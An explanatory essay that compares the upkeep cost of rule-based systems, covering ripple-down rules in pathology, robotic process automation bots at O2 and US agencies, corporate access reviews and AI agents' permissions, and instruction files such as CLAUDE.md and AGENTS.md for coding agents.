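One comparison sets the 77 seconds against 38 to 385 minutes a rule for standard methods, which would make ripple-down rules 30 to 300 times faster. The figures for standard methods match an online survey in which about 60 people who build rule-based systems described the largest rule base they had worked on in the previous five years. The mean was 1,969 rules and nine person-months, and the median was 120 rules and 5.5 person-months. If a person works 140 hours a month, the means give 38 minutes a rule and the medians give 385. The tenfold range therefore comes from averaging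 the same answers in two ways, not from differences between easy and hard projects. One system with 63,000 rules, some of them learned by a program, seems to account for about half of all the rules in the survey and pulls the 38-minute figure down.

More importantly, the survey and the logs measure different things. Survey respondents estimated the whole development effort, which would normally include design, testing and debugging, while the logs cover only the time spent adding rules. The rules also differ in size. A rule in the survey had nine conditions on average, while a ripple-down rule can have just one because it inherits the others from the rules above it. Ripple-down rules may well be much faster to write, but these numbers aren't enough to work out how much faster.

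The 77-second figure excludes most of the thinking. According to the appendix, a pathologist who decides to add a rule has already spotted the feature that calls for it and only has to select it on the screen. The figure also excludes a few days of training, any starter rules that the company's staff wrote, and the work of connecting the software to the laboratory's information system, which the appendix describes as a major issue in every deployment.

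The largest omission is probably the time pathologists spent checking reports. If they checked 15% of the 6.3 million cases at an assumed 30 seconds each, they spent about 7,900 hours checking, 22 times as long as they spent adding rules. That is 29 minutes of checking per rule, not far below the lower figure for standard methods.

Whether that time counts as extra work created by the rules depends on what the pathologists would have done otherwise. If they already reviewed and commented on every report, the checking adds no work, and the system saves them the writing. Richards reports that adding rules took considerably less time than writing the interpretations by hand. If the laboratory previously sent out numbers without comments, both the comments and the checking are new work, and the benefit is better reports rather than saved time.

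### Correcting a personal agent the same way

On *Paul Compton's home page*, Compton describes using the method as a wrapper around another system that need not consist of rules, such as a machine-learning model. The other system's answer stands unless a ripple-down rule overrides it, and people add rules only to correct its mistakes. In one published example, this improved the detection of duplicate invoices. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) applies the method to an autonomous agent's choice of goals. At first the goal is always "none." A correction adds the exception that if a person is buried, the goal is to unbury them, and the software stores a copy of the agent's data at that moment as the cornerstone case.

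The manager from the first section could treat her scheduling agent the same way. Instead of spending three hours writing a page of constraints, she would let the agent work and correct its mistakes. With one request in twenty going wrong, she would add about one rule a month. That would take her about 77 seconds, far less than the 20 minutes a month she was spending on upkeep.

She would learn more slowly than a laboratory does. The practice in the logs added a rule every 380 cases. The St Vincent's laboratory would have handled that many in a day, but she would need 19 months to see as many requests. Her preferences about meetings are much simpler than pathology, so she would soon have rules for common situations, but a rare one might not come up for years.

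Naming the difference between two emails would also be harder than naming it between two blood-test reports, because the reports have fixed fields and an email has no field for "urgent" or "former colleague". The University of New South Wales slides list the choice of suitable concepts as an open research problem, because unsuitable ones make the work take much longer and the trees grow much larger. A language model could label each email, but it would sometimes get the labels wrong. Models that learn from a user's decisions without writing a rule don't need her to name the feature.

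A pathologist can usually judge a comment from the report in front of her. The manager would see a bad booking in her calendar, but not an invitation that the agent wrongly declined. Researchers have tried to make expert systems flag doubtful cases themselves. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aimed at a system that would recognize a case beyond its competence and ask for help. Richards describes a version that recorded which values had occurred with each comment and warned when a new report fell outside them. It needed extra knowledge to suppress pointless checks, such as looking for ovulation data in a man's report.

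Pathologists also check reports because it is part of their job, while the manager delegated her scheduling so that she could stop looking at it. At a minute per request, checking takes her 20 minutes a month, many times as long as she spends on the rules. If she stops checking, she will find only the errors that cause trouble, and the rules will improve more slowly. Laboratories face the same trade-off when they let reports go out unchecked.

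The biggest difference is that a pathologist rejects a comment before the report leaves the laboratory, so the mistake does almost no harm, whereas the manager's agent may already have sent its reply when she corrects it. If each error wastes 50 minutes, as in the earlier example, a new rule takes about 51 minutes of her time once the error is included. Under a strict version of the method, the agent would have to tell one client about another's meeting before she added a rule against it.

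She could have the agent save its replies as drafts, which would put her in the pathologist's position, but then every reply would need her approval. It would take less work to write rules in advance for the few actions she couldn't undo, and add other rules as mistakes come up. PEIRS also launched with 200 rules already written.

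## Office software robots and the cost of keeping them running

A lot of office work is copying data between programs whose screens and forms keep changing. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does this work by operating the same screens a clerk would use. The software, known as a bot, logs in, copies an amount from one window and types it into another.

*A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) traces RPA back to screen scrapers, which recorded a user's mouse movements and replayed them. A company can use a bot to automate work in an old system without rewriting the system. But the bot follows only the steps in its script, so somebody has to write down everything a clerk does, including steps a clerk would take without being told. How much upkeep the bot needs depends on how often other people change the programs it uses.

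### One invoice bot

For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024), Wornow, Narayan and colleagues interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large company that sells to other businesses. Twenty people there did the work a bot was meant to take over. When a contract arrived by email, an analyst found the relevant terms and typed them into the accounting system, which could take 40 minutes.

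An RPA project starts with process mapping, in which a specialist writes down each step: open the attachment, find the customer number, look up the customer, enter the amount, press "Save". A developer then turns each step into an instruction. To find the customer number, for example, the bot might search the contract for five digits, a hyphen and four more digits. The company struggled to define the work accurately and to learn the vendor's programming tools. The project took over 12 months, and the company paid the vendor $150,000 and outside consultants $100,000. Three employees also helped connect the bot to the company's other systems.

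Process mapping tends to capture the "happy path", the way the work goes when nothing unusual happens. A contract with two customer numbers, or with a number missing the hyphen, is an exception that the bot has to pass to a person. If the same exception keeps coming up, a developer adds a branch to the script. The bot got 60% of cases right at launch and took six more months to reach 95%.

Even a script that covers the exceptions can stop working when something around it changes:

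- **A moved button.** If the script stores the position of "Save" on the screen, the bot clicks on empty space. Practitioners interviewed by The Enterprisers Project recommend searching for a field's label instead, but then the bot breaks when a new release changes the label.
- **A new form field.** If the accounting system starts to require a cost centre, it rejects every invoice the bot enters. A developer has to add the field, and someone has to decide what goes in it.
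- **A changed policy.** Suppose invoices above $50,000 now need a second approval. If nothing on the screen has changed, the bot carries on and enters the large invoices without approval.

The policy change is the most dangerous of these because it produces no error message. Smaller changes can also stop a bot. TechTarget's examples include browser upgrades, a reset screen resolution and expired credentials. If the bot runs at night, staff may not find out until morning, when they see that the work is missing. Daase, Pandey and colleagues interviewed three practitioners for *Sustainability in Robotic Process Automation*, and one said that it is the user who notices when a bot malfunctions.

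The invoice company assigned two full-time employees to monitor the bot, fix bugs, add new formats and inspect the output. An outside firm also checked batches by hand. Five people working with the bot did what 20 had done before. If the five don't include the two monitors, the company needed 13 fewer people, which would save $1.3 million a year at the $100,000 a person assumed earlier for DEC. Setting up the bot cost about $550,000, counting the three employees for a year, so it would have paid for itself in about five months of full operation.

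The company nevertheless decided not to automate any other work this way, because the implementation had been too painful. The saving also depended on catching the bot's errors. One wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and at $10,000 each, 130 uncaught errors a year would have cancelled the saving. Twenty people spending 40 minutes on each contract could handle about 50,000 a year, and a bot that is 95% accurate would get 2,500 of those wrong. The checkers would have had to catch about 95% of these errors for the company to break even. The real figure was probably somewhat lower, since the analysts must have made mistakes too.

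### Telefónica O2

The best-documented success is at O2, a British mobile phone company owned by Telefónica. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how its back office used RPA for tasks such as SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a new card. Blue Prism, which sold O2 the software, sponsored the research, and many of the details come from Wayne Butterfield, the manager who introduced RPA at O2.

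Before automating anything, O2 looked for work it could drop. Staff had been checking hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that hadn't gone out. Eliminating and simplifying tasks like this reduced the number of staff by 10%.

In 2010 O2 tried RPA on two simple, high-volume tasks, and the trial took two weeks. The bot made so many transactions so quickly that the fraud team went looking for an intruder. O2's IT department automated two similar tasks with conventional software in three weeks, but this needed IT developers and would have taken up to three years to recover its cost. O2 expected to recover the cost of automating ten processes with RPA in ten months.

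Two back-office employees at O2 without programming qualifications took a week's course and then worked alongside a Blue Prism consultant for a month. They were almost fully independent after about 12 weeks, whereas DEC needed about a year to train each person who maintained XCON. O2 later trained a third employee.

By April 2015 these three people had automated 15 core processes, which handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, or about 35% of the back office's volume. O2 was running more than 160 robots, each a single software licence. It reported a 12-month payback period and a three-year return of 650 to 800%. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a later journal article on the same case, gives annual returns of up to 200%, close to a third of the lower three-year figure.

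The staffing figures are plausible. O2's contractor in India had about 250 people on back-office work and would have needed almost 500 without the bots. If the bots replaced 250 people who each worked 140 hours a month, each transaction would have taken a person 4.7 minutes, which is reasonable for a SIM swap. The three developers' time comes to about three seconds a transaction. That leaves out licences, servers and the staff who dealt with exceptions. O2 also spent 16 weeks getting its servers to run the bots fast enough, and the machine that controlled the bots failed when their number grew from 20 to about 80.

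The case study gives no error rate and doesn't separate upkeep from development, but it describes one expensive gap in the rules. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have realized they wanted one phone, but the bot shipped them several. Butterfield said O2 had to add "common sense" rules even to processes whose rules had seemed sufficient.

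O2 automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Three people work about 25,200 minutes a month, enough for roughly 1,250 transactions a week at 4.7 minutes each. O2's own rule of thumb for simple tasks was about 1,000 transactions a week.

### How often RPA fails

EY, a consulting firm that carries out RPA projects, says it has seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial projects fail. The figure comes from EY's own experience, though people often quote it as a failure rate for the whole industry, and EY doesn't define failure. Companies often call EY in after a first attempt has gone wrong, so it probably sees more failures than average. Better figures are hard to find. Daase and colleagues cite a review that found most writing on RPA consisted of position papers, white papers, case studies and experiences aimed at senior managers.

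McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role* claims, without citing a study, that robotic process automation can cut the cost of a process by nearly 80%, but it also describes problems with upkeep. Because bots look easy to configure, people request many changes that add no value. Once a company has hundreds of bots, the change requests and technical exceptions could bring all of them to a halt. Outside contractors often build the bots and leave the repairs to employees who don't know the code.

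The most detailed evidence of failure comes from a government audit. HUD OIG's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) examined bots at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The auditors asked the offices that were supposed to be using them and found seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job. They also found what the department had paid contractors for some of the bots:

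| Task | Contractor cost (at least) | Expected hours saved a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding employees about overdue security training | $489,885 | 100 | Never used in production |
| Reassigning employees' roles in an IT system | $408,238 | 316 | About $250 per hour saved over five years |
| Emailing grant recipients | $104,811 | 80 | Judged impractical, with little advantage over a mail merge |

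The department had relied on estimates made before development and never measured what the finished bots saved. One bot, which was supposed to save 9,100 hours a year, took about three years to build, and by then staff had done the work by hand. It was the only one of the 14 bots whose estimated savings met O2's threshold of three jobs. The department stopped funding its main RPA contract in March 2022, and its own staff couldn't properly maintain the bots if they broke. As in Gill's survey of expert systems, losing the developers endangered even the systems that worked.

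The same audit mentioned that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, had reported much better results, though the auditors hadn't tested its figures. Nine months later, GSA's own inspector general (GSA OIG) found that the agency lacked evidence for its claimed savings, which included more than 240,000 hours a year. The bots may well have saved a lot of time, but nobody could show how much. GSA OIG's follow-up, *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), concluded that the agency had since taken appropriate corrective action.

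### Which processes are worth automating

High volume helps most, as the payback formula implies. O2's minimum is three full-time jobs' worth of work. EY's is half a job, but even that is about 50 times the 80 minutes a month that the manager in the first section spends on meeting requests. Long tasks can also add up to a high volume, since thirty cases a day at 45 minutes each would keep three people busy.

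Stable screens matter because each change can require a repair. Wornow and colleagues also describe a hospital that spent about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars on a bot for billing work. The bot handled two narrow tasks for one insurer and one department. It saved about a fifth of one job, or $20,000 a year at $100,000 a person. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it, and the hospital had to build an API, a direct connection between programs, to make the bot more reliable. The hospital also had to pay the vendor out of those savings to maintain the bot, and managers still reviewed its output by hand.

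A rare exception takes about as long to program as a common one, so the programming time per case is much higher. Suppose a developer needs a day (480 minutes) to write and test a new branch, and a clerk needs ten minutes to deal with an unusual invoice. If 50 invoices a month are in a foreign currency, a branch for them works out to less than a minute per case over the first year. If a supplier sends an invoice in two currencies three times a year, a branch for that works out to 160 minutes per case. The break-even point is 48 cases in the first year. A rarely used branch is also more likely to be broken when the company needs it, because it may not have been run since the screens last changed.

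Similarly, EY estimates that automating the easiest 70% of a process takes two to four weeks, and that automating the other 30% can take another two to four. Each percentage point of that 30% can therefore take more than twice as long to automate. EY recommends leaving that 30% to people at first. This works only if the bot can detect the cases it should leave alone, which O2's bot failed to do when it treated the duplicate iPhone orders as ordinary ones.

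### What language-model agents change

An agent that can read a screen should need fewer instructions than a script. In *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025) automated three standard exercises with scripts in UiPath, a robotic process automation (RPA) tool, and again with written instructions to Anthropic's Computer Use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared a script and an agent on a real task, downloading breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. They ran both twice, a week apart. Their agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model.

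| Task | Setup time (script / agent) | Running time (script / agent) | Success (script / agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form whose layout keeps changing | 40 min / never finished | 140 s / never finished | 10 of 10 runs / 0 of 1 |
| Watching a share price | 38 min / 10 min | 54 s / 110 s | 10 of 10 runs / 9 of 10 |
| Copying data from four invoices | 240 min / 15 min | 20 s / 203 s | 10 of 10 runs / 6 of 10 |
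| Downloading scan reports | not measured | 16 s / 207 s per patient | 98.9% / 96.5% of decisions correct |

The agent's clearest advantage is in setup time, although Průcha and colleagues timed only one developer, once per task. The developer spent two of the four hours on the invoice script learning to extract text from images and correcting a formatting mistake. Even without those two hours, the agent was eight times faster to set up. The advantage was probably smaller at the laboratory, where Schulz and colleagues wrote ordinary code to filter the reports, save them and detect duplicates. They no longer had to specify every click, but they had to instruct the agent never to return to the login screen, never to repeat a patient search and never to extract a report by itself.

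The agents were two to 13 times slower, which matters little when nobody is waiting. Running costs matter more at high volume. The laboratory agent cost 18.7 cents a report, and the script cost 3 cents. At 100 reports a month, the script saves about $16, which wouldn't pay for a single repair. At O2's 450,000 transactions a month, the same difference would be about $70,000, enough to pay for a large maintenance team.

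Reliability was the agents' main weakness. On the invoice task, the agent sometimes opened an office program it didn't need, which usually made the run fail. With only ten runs, the difference from the script could be due to chance. At an assumed $60 an hour, the 225 minutes saved in setup were worth $225, enough to pay for 800 runs at about $0.28 each. If failures continued at the same rate and each took a person ten minutes to fix, the average cost per run would rise to $4.28, and the saving would be gone after 53 runs.

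The laboratory agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and instructions were the same. Schulz and colleagues couldn't explain why. The script downloaded five wrong documents over the two rounds. Its logs showed that it had sometimes read the wrong part of the page, and the problem didn't come back after a correction. An unexplained error is harder to prevent, so somebody has to keep checking for it. Both agents used models far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so a current agent would probably make fewer errors.

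Neither study measured upkeep, where agents might help most. The laboratory's website kept the same layout throughout the test. The form in the first exercise did change, and the agent kept finding the right fields until the application froze. But the script also handled the changes in all ten runs.

An agent should handle a moved button easily. If a form has a new required field, the agent might enter something plausible but wrong, which is worse than stopping. A changed policy is no easier for an agent than for a script, because someone has to update either one. The ability to read screens would not have prevented the yearly turnover of XCON's rules either. But changing a sentence in an agent's instructions takes much less time than reprogramming a bot, so a rare exception could be worth covering.

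A company can also use a language model to write the script. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work by Posedaru and colleagues, who had a model write code to extract data from web pages and then ran it without the model. The company would pay for the model only when it needed a new script or a repair, and each run would cost as little as it does with RPA. Someone would still have to check every repaired script, because a script can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, as the bot that shipped the extra iPhones did.

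## Corporate access reviews, where managers must recheck every permission

Nothing breaks when employees keep access they no longer need, so outdated permissions are easier to miss than an office bot that needs repairs after somebody changes a screen or a form. Many companies therefore recheck permissions on a fixed schedule, in a process called an access review. A reviewer, usually a manager or the person responsible for an application, goes through a list of who may do what and decides whether to keep or revoke each permission.

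### How people end up with too much access

A permission allows one operation on one resource, such as reading the payroll file or approving an invoice. The simplest way to record permissions is an access control list, which names the people who may use a given resource. An employee who moves from payroll to marketing will ask for new permissions, but few people ask to lose their old ones, so permissions accumulate. *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), a report for the US standards institute NIST, calls this permission drift.

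Users also accumulate unneeded permissions when administrators fix "access denied" errors by granting too much access. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) cites anecdotal evidence that this happens often. Employees with too little access to do their jobs, on the other hand, may borrow a colleague's account. *How users bypass access control* examines such problems through the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company.

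Most unneeded permissions do no harm, but some combinations are dangerous. Someone who can both add a supplier to the accounting system and pay its invoices could pay a company that doesn't exist.

### What the rules require

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2025), or PCI DSS, covers companies that handle card payments. Requirement 7.2.4, which myctrl.tools reproduces, became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Companies must review all user accounts, including those of outside vendors, and their access privileges at least once every six months. They must deal with any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate.

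The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is less specific. It requires companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and an access review is one way to show auditors that those controls work. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) also lists international banking rules and the US health privacy law HIPAA as reasons for reviews. It adds that reviews are usually required only once a year, but some organizations hold them quarterly because they worry that too few managers will take part in any one round.

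Suppose a manager has 12 staff with 40 permissions each. She must make 480 decisions in every review round, which takes 80 minutes if she spends ten seconds on each and eight hours if she spends a minute. Two rounds a year take 2 hours 40 minutes at the faster pace and two full working days at the slower one. Quarterly reviews double both figures.

In ten seconds, a manager can recognize a familiar application and remember whether someone uses it, but can't find out what an obscure permission does. One company told O'Connor and Loomis that its business managers didn't understand names such as those of mainframe transactions. Administrators who understand the names may not know what each employee's job involves. For *Real life challenges in access-control management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators and found that the people who make access policies are not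 the ones who implement them.

### Do reviewers really check?

A European telecommunications company with more than 15,000 employees let researchers analyse one of its quarterly reviews. Kern (2026) reprints the study in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided. If each decision took ten seconds, the reviewers spent about 13 minutes for every permission they revoked, or about 77 minutes if each decision took a minute.

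These figures don't prove that the reviewers approved permissions without considering them. Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% with ten experts' estimate that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. But the experts weren't describing this company, which had held a review three months earlier and so should have had fewer permissions left to revoke.

The researchers also looked for mistaken approvals. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, so that it could predict from a few attributes of the employee and the permission whether that reviewer would have kept it. The models of all the other reviewers then voted on each approval. In the first attempt they voted to keep almost everything. They had learned from data that consisted almost entirely of approvals, and many were voting on departments and applications that their own reviewer had never dealt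 with. The researchers therefore gave each model a weight for its experience with similar cases:

score = total experience of the models that vote to keep / total experience of all the voting models

Suppose two models with an experience of 0.1 vote to keep a permission, and one with an experience of 0.9 votes to revoke it. If the votes counted equally, the score would be 0.67, above the threshold of 0.6. Weighting them by experience lowers the score to 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18, so the method flags the approval as suspicious.

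The method flagged 33 of the 34,744 approvals for one large application, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. That is less than one approval in a thousand, but the researchers set a strict threshold to keep the list short, so the true number of mistakes could be much higher. Four of the mistakes were approvals for two employees who had left the company during the previous month. Their manager had revoked their other permissions, but a system administrator who hadn't been told they had left kept these four. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. Some of the haste may have come from approval fatigue, which also affects programmers who supervise coding agents.

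Researchers can measure accuracy properly only when they know the right answers. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students in Germany a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The page contained all the information the students needed. They took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. I estimate from the averages that they kept about 20 of the 80 excessive permissions and revoked nine or ten of the 80 that the staff needed.

 

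Slower students were no more accurate in general, but the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than the rest. Two students gave the same answer to every question. A third of the students started with "keep" preselected for every permission. They took 19 minutes, compared with 26 for those with nothing preselected, and were about as accurate. Another third started with "revoke" preselected. They revoked more permissions, but the staff needed most of the extra ones.

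If the manager with 480 decisions were as accurate as the average student, and the experts' guess of 22.8% held for her team, she would remove about 80 excessive permissions, miss nearly 30 and take away more than 40 that her staff need. If each of those took half an hour to restore, her mistakes would add over 20 hours of work, far more than the review itself. She would probably make fewer mistakes, because she knows her staff better than the students knew an invented department. Even so, she has good reason to approve when in doubt. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice a wrongful revocation and hold the reviewer responsible, while a wrongful approval stays hidden and earlier reviewers share the blame.

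Making reviewers work harder doesn't necessarily make them think. One expert required a written note for each permission, and a reviewer filled every note with question marks.

A better interface can save reviewers time. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface called AuthzMap to meet these needs and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. (The abstract of Jaferian's thesis from the same year, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number as 430.) AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another.

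Surveys by software vendors are weaker evidence. Zluri, which sells access review software, surveyed 215 people with a say over access reviews at US companies with 500 to 5,000 employees. It reports that 47% run reviews quarterly and 27% monthly, and that one round takes a working week. The frequencies are plausible, but the week is the respondents' own estimate, and Zluri benefits if reviews look expensive. This kind of survey also can't establish how many of the decisions were right.

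### Grouping permissions into roles

Companies can reduce the number of decisions by grouping permissions into roles. Under role-based access control, a bank gives the role "teller" all the permissions a teller needs and assigns that role to each teller. When a teller becomes a loan officer, an administrator changes that person's role instead of dozens of individual permissions.

Suppose each of the manager's 12 staff has 40 permissions, 35 of which come from one of three roles. She then has to confirm 12 role assignments and 60 individual permissions. At a minute each, these decisions take 72 minutes, which is less than the 80 minutes she spent on 480 decisions at ten seconds each. Somebody also has to check the 35 permissions in each role, which takes another 105 minutes, but other teams with the same roles can share that work.

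O'Connor and Loomis estimated the savings from a 2010 survey and interviews. The organizations that took part employed 2 million people.

| Source of the saving | Hours per employee per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators spend less time granting permissions | 0.035 | $2.38 |
| New employees wait less for access | 0.55 | $29.80 |
| IT staff spend less time maintaining and certifying the access policy | 0.72 | $65.95 |
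| Business staff spend less time on the same work | 0.45 | $44.79 |
| Total | 1.76 | $142.92 |

Introducing roles cost $241.01 per employee, plus $1.47 a year in fees. IT staff and managers spent about two hours per employee designing roles and matching people and permissions to them, and this time made up most of the cost. The payback formula gives 241.01 / (142.92 − 1.47) years, or about 20 months. Introducing roles typically took 18 months, so if the savings began only at the end, a company would break even just over three years after it started.

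More than three-quarters of the saving comes from maintaining and certifying the policy, which includes other work besides access reviews, so the saving on reviews alone must be smaller. The figures also depend on what access managers reported, and nobody timed the work. Reported savings can differ widely from actual ones, as they did with the US housing department's bots. Still, 84% of the adopters said that roles had made their access policy more efficient to maintain, and roles would pay for themselves within a few years even if the estimated saving were well above the real one.

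O'Connor and Loomis expect that defining and maintaining a role will always cost too much for some users and permissions, much as a rare kind of invoice isn't worth programming into a bot. A company that keeps adding roles for special cases also ends up with many roles to maintain. One financial company in Kern's dissertation had about 4,500 employees and 2,494 roles, more than one for every two employees.

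The same company had found a compact way to record which permissions no one person may combine. It sorted the sensitive permissions into 14 classes and listed 32 pairs of classes that must stay separate. For example, one class might cover adding suppliers and another paying them. Including the class labels on 274 permissions and 209 roles, the company had 529 items to maintain. The researchers calculated that writing the same limits as pairs of roles would take 12,295 rules. With classes, a new permission needs only a label, and software can work out the conflicting pairs.

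### Role mining and old mistakes

Because designing roles takes so much time, researchers have developed ways to infer them from the permissions people already have. This is called role mining. In its simplest form, a program looks for groups of people with the same permissions and proposes a role for each group. Here is an invented accounting team:

| Employee | Ledger | Invoices | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
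| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | yes | no |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla helped with payroll two years ago and should have lost that access when they finished. A program that looks for the fewest roles, and tolerates small deviations from the table, may propose a single "accountant" role with all three permissions. Dev would then get access to payroll, as would every accountant hired later. A program that reproduces the table exactly would create a separate payroll role for Ana, Ben and Carla, which would make an old mistake look deliberate.

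The mistake also becomes harder to find. In the next review, the manager correctly confirms that Ana is an accountant, but sees the payroll permission only by looking inside the role. Role mining works better on rare mistakes. If only Ana had access to payroll, the program would probably leave that permission out of the role, and her access would stand out as an exception.

Kern finds many methods for reproducing a given set of permissions but little research on whether the set is correct. Many methods also assume a company can replace all its rules at once, whereas the people responsible need changes they can understand and decide on one at a time. The telecommunications study had a similar problem when its models learned from past reviews to approve almost everything. Software that learns a user's permissions from that user's choices could pick up careless approvals in the same way.

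### Reviewing what agents may do

Companies that use AI agents also have to review the agents' permissions. Kern lists non-human identities, such as program accounts, among recent trends that make access control more complex. But the reviews in Kern's dissertation and in the student experiment covered only people's permissions, so they give no direct evidence of how well managers would review an agent's.

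The PCI DSS rule closest to covering AI agents is requirement 7.2.5.1, which WithPCI reproduces. Companies must periodically review the accounts that applications and systems use, at a frequency they set through their own risk analysis. The requirement doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent with its own account would probably fall under it. If an agent works through an employee's account instead, the six-month rule for user accounts applies. The reviewer would then judge whether the permissions suit the employee's job, although the agent may need only a few of them.

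If each of the manager's 12 staff also had an agent with 15 permissions, she would have 180 more decisions to make in every review, which would take three hours at a minute each. A review every six months could easily miss a permission that an agent needed for one afternoon, because an agent's tasks can change with every instruction, while an employee's job may stay the same for years.

Agents should be easier to review than employees in one respect: an agent that wrongly loses a permission can stop and ask for it back, while an employee might lose a morning's work. A company could let an agent's permissions expire after a month without use and have reviewers concentrate on the ones it does use. A permission needed only at the end of the year would lapse, but restoring it takes a minute. Where a password is the only protection, PCI DSS already lets a company analyse accounts continuously,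 using data such as location, access times and the resources people use, instead of having users change the password every 90 days.

Language models might also help reviewers, for example by explaining what an obscure permission does. Kern suggests using them to find errors in permission data but knew of no research that had tried this. The student experiment gives some idea of what suggestions can achieve. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. When it was right, 17.8% of the permissions that students kept were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. Even perfect suggestions would therefore have left most of the errors in place. However, the students saw the same answer preselected for every permission, so they had little reason to trust it. Reviewers would probably follow a language model's advice more often, including when it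 was wrong.

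## Instruction files written for coding agents

Permissions decide which files an agent can open, but they can't tell it to use British spelling or to run the tests before it finishes. Programmers put that kind of guidance in an instruction file. They keep the file in the project's repository, the shared folder that holds the code and its history. A coding agent, which edits code and runs commands, loads it at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and the code editor Cursor has its own rules files. A short one might look like this:

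```
# Instructions for this project
- Use British spelling in any text that customers will see.
- Run `make test` before you finish.
- Never edit anything in the billing/ folder.
```

All three lines are standing rules, but no software enforces them. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex both send the file to the model as a message. Claude Code adds a note that these instructions override default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly, while Codex adds a heading that marks the file as instructions. The model will usually leave the billing folder alone, but it can still edit it. A permission rule in the tool itself would block the edit. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, points out that a missed instruction may go unnoticed unless developers add a separate check.

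### What developers write, and how the files grow

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files. The median length was 335 words for Codex, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 332 files, 76% covered testing and 71% covered code details such as style, but only 15% mentioned security. Most of the text therefore explains how to do the job, and little of it sets limits. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) found a similar mixture in 401 repositories with Cursor rules: conventions, guidelines, project facts, directives to the model and examples.

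Developers keep updating these files. The 922 Claude Code files had 5,655 commits (saved changes) in total, or about five edits each after the first version. Edits typically came a day apart, which suggests that developers were responding to new needs in the project. Someone debugging a prompt would try again within minutes. In a sample of 100 edits, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 removed some. Instructions accumulate, as employees' permissions do, because people notice a missing one sooner than an unnecessary one.

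Some old lines in instruction files become wrong. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that found possibly outdated references to code in 23% of 356 repositories. One project's AGENTS.md gave a command for running some of its tests, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 and had since edited the file twice without correcting the line. To measure the effect of the outdated line, Mehtiyev and colleagues planted small bugs and had agents fix them with the line left as it was, corrected or deleted.

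When the instruction file's line on how to run the tests was outdated, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct line. In 19 of 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, although the command often appeared to succeed. The agents still fixed the bug nearly every time, so a developer who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Deleting the line didn't help Sonnet much, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. In two other projects, an outdated line did no measurable harm.

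An outdated command adds only two extra tool calls, so on this evidence fixing it isn't urgent. An outdated prohibition is more dangerous. If someone renames the billing folder "payments", the third line in the example no longer protects it, and no error message appears.

Outdated style rules can also spread through new code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence that told them to prioritize the existing code raised the share of choices that matched that code from 4% to 91%. The sentence needs almost no upkeep, but it would override any rule a developer wrote to change the existing code's style.

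### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks, with and without an instruction file, and used hidden tests to judge the results. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) later ran a smaller test with newer models.

| Test | Who wrote the file | Success rate | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
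| Gloaguen and colleagues, 300 tasks in popular projects | a model | down 0.5% | up 20% |
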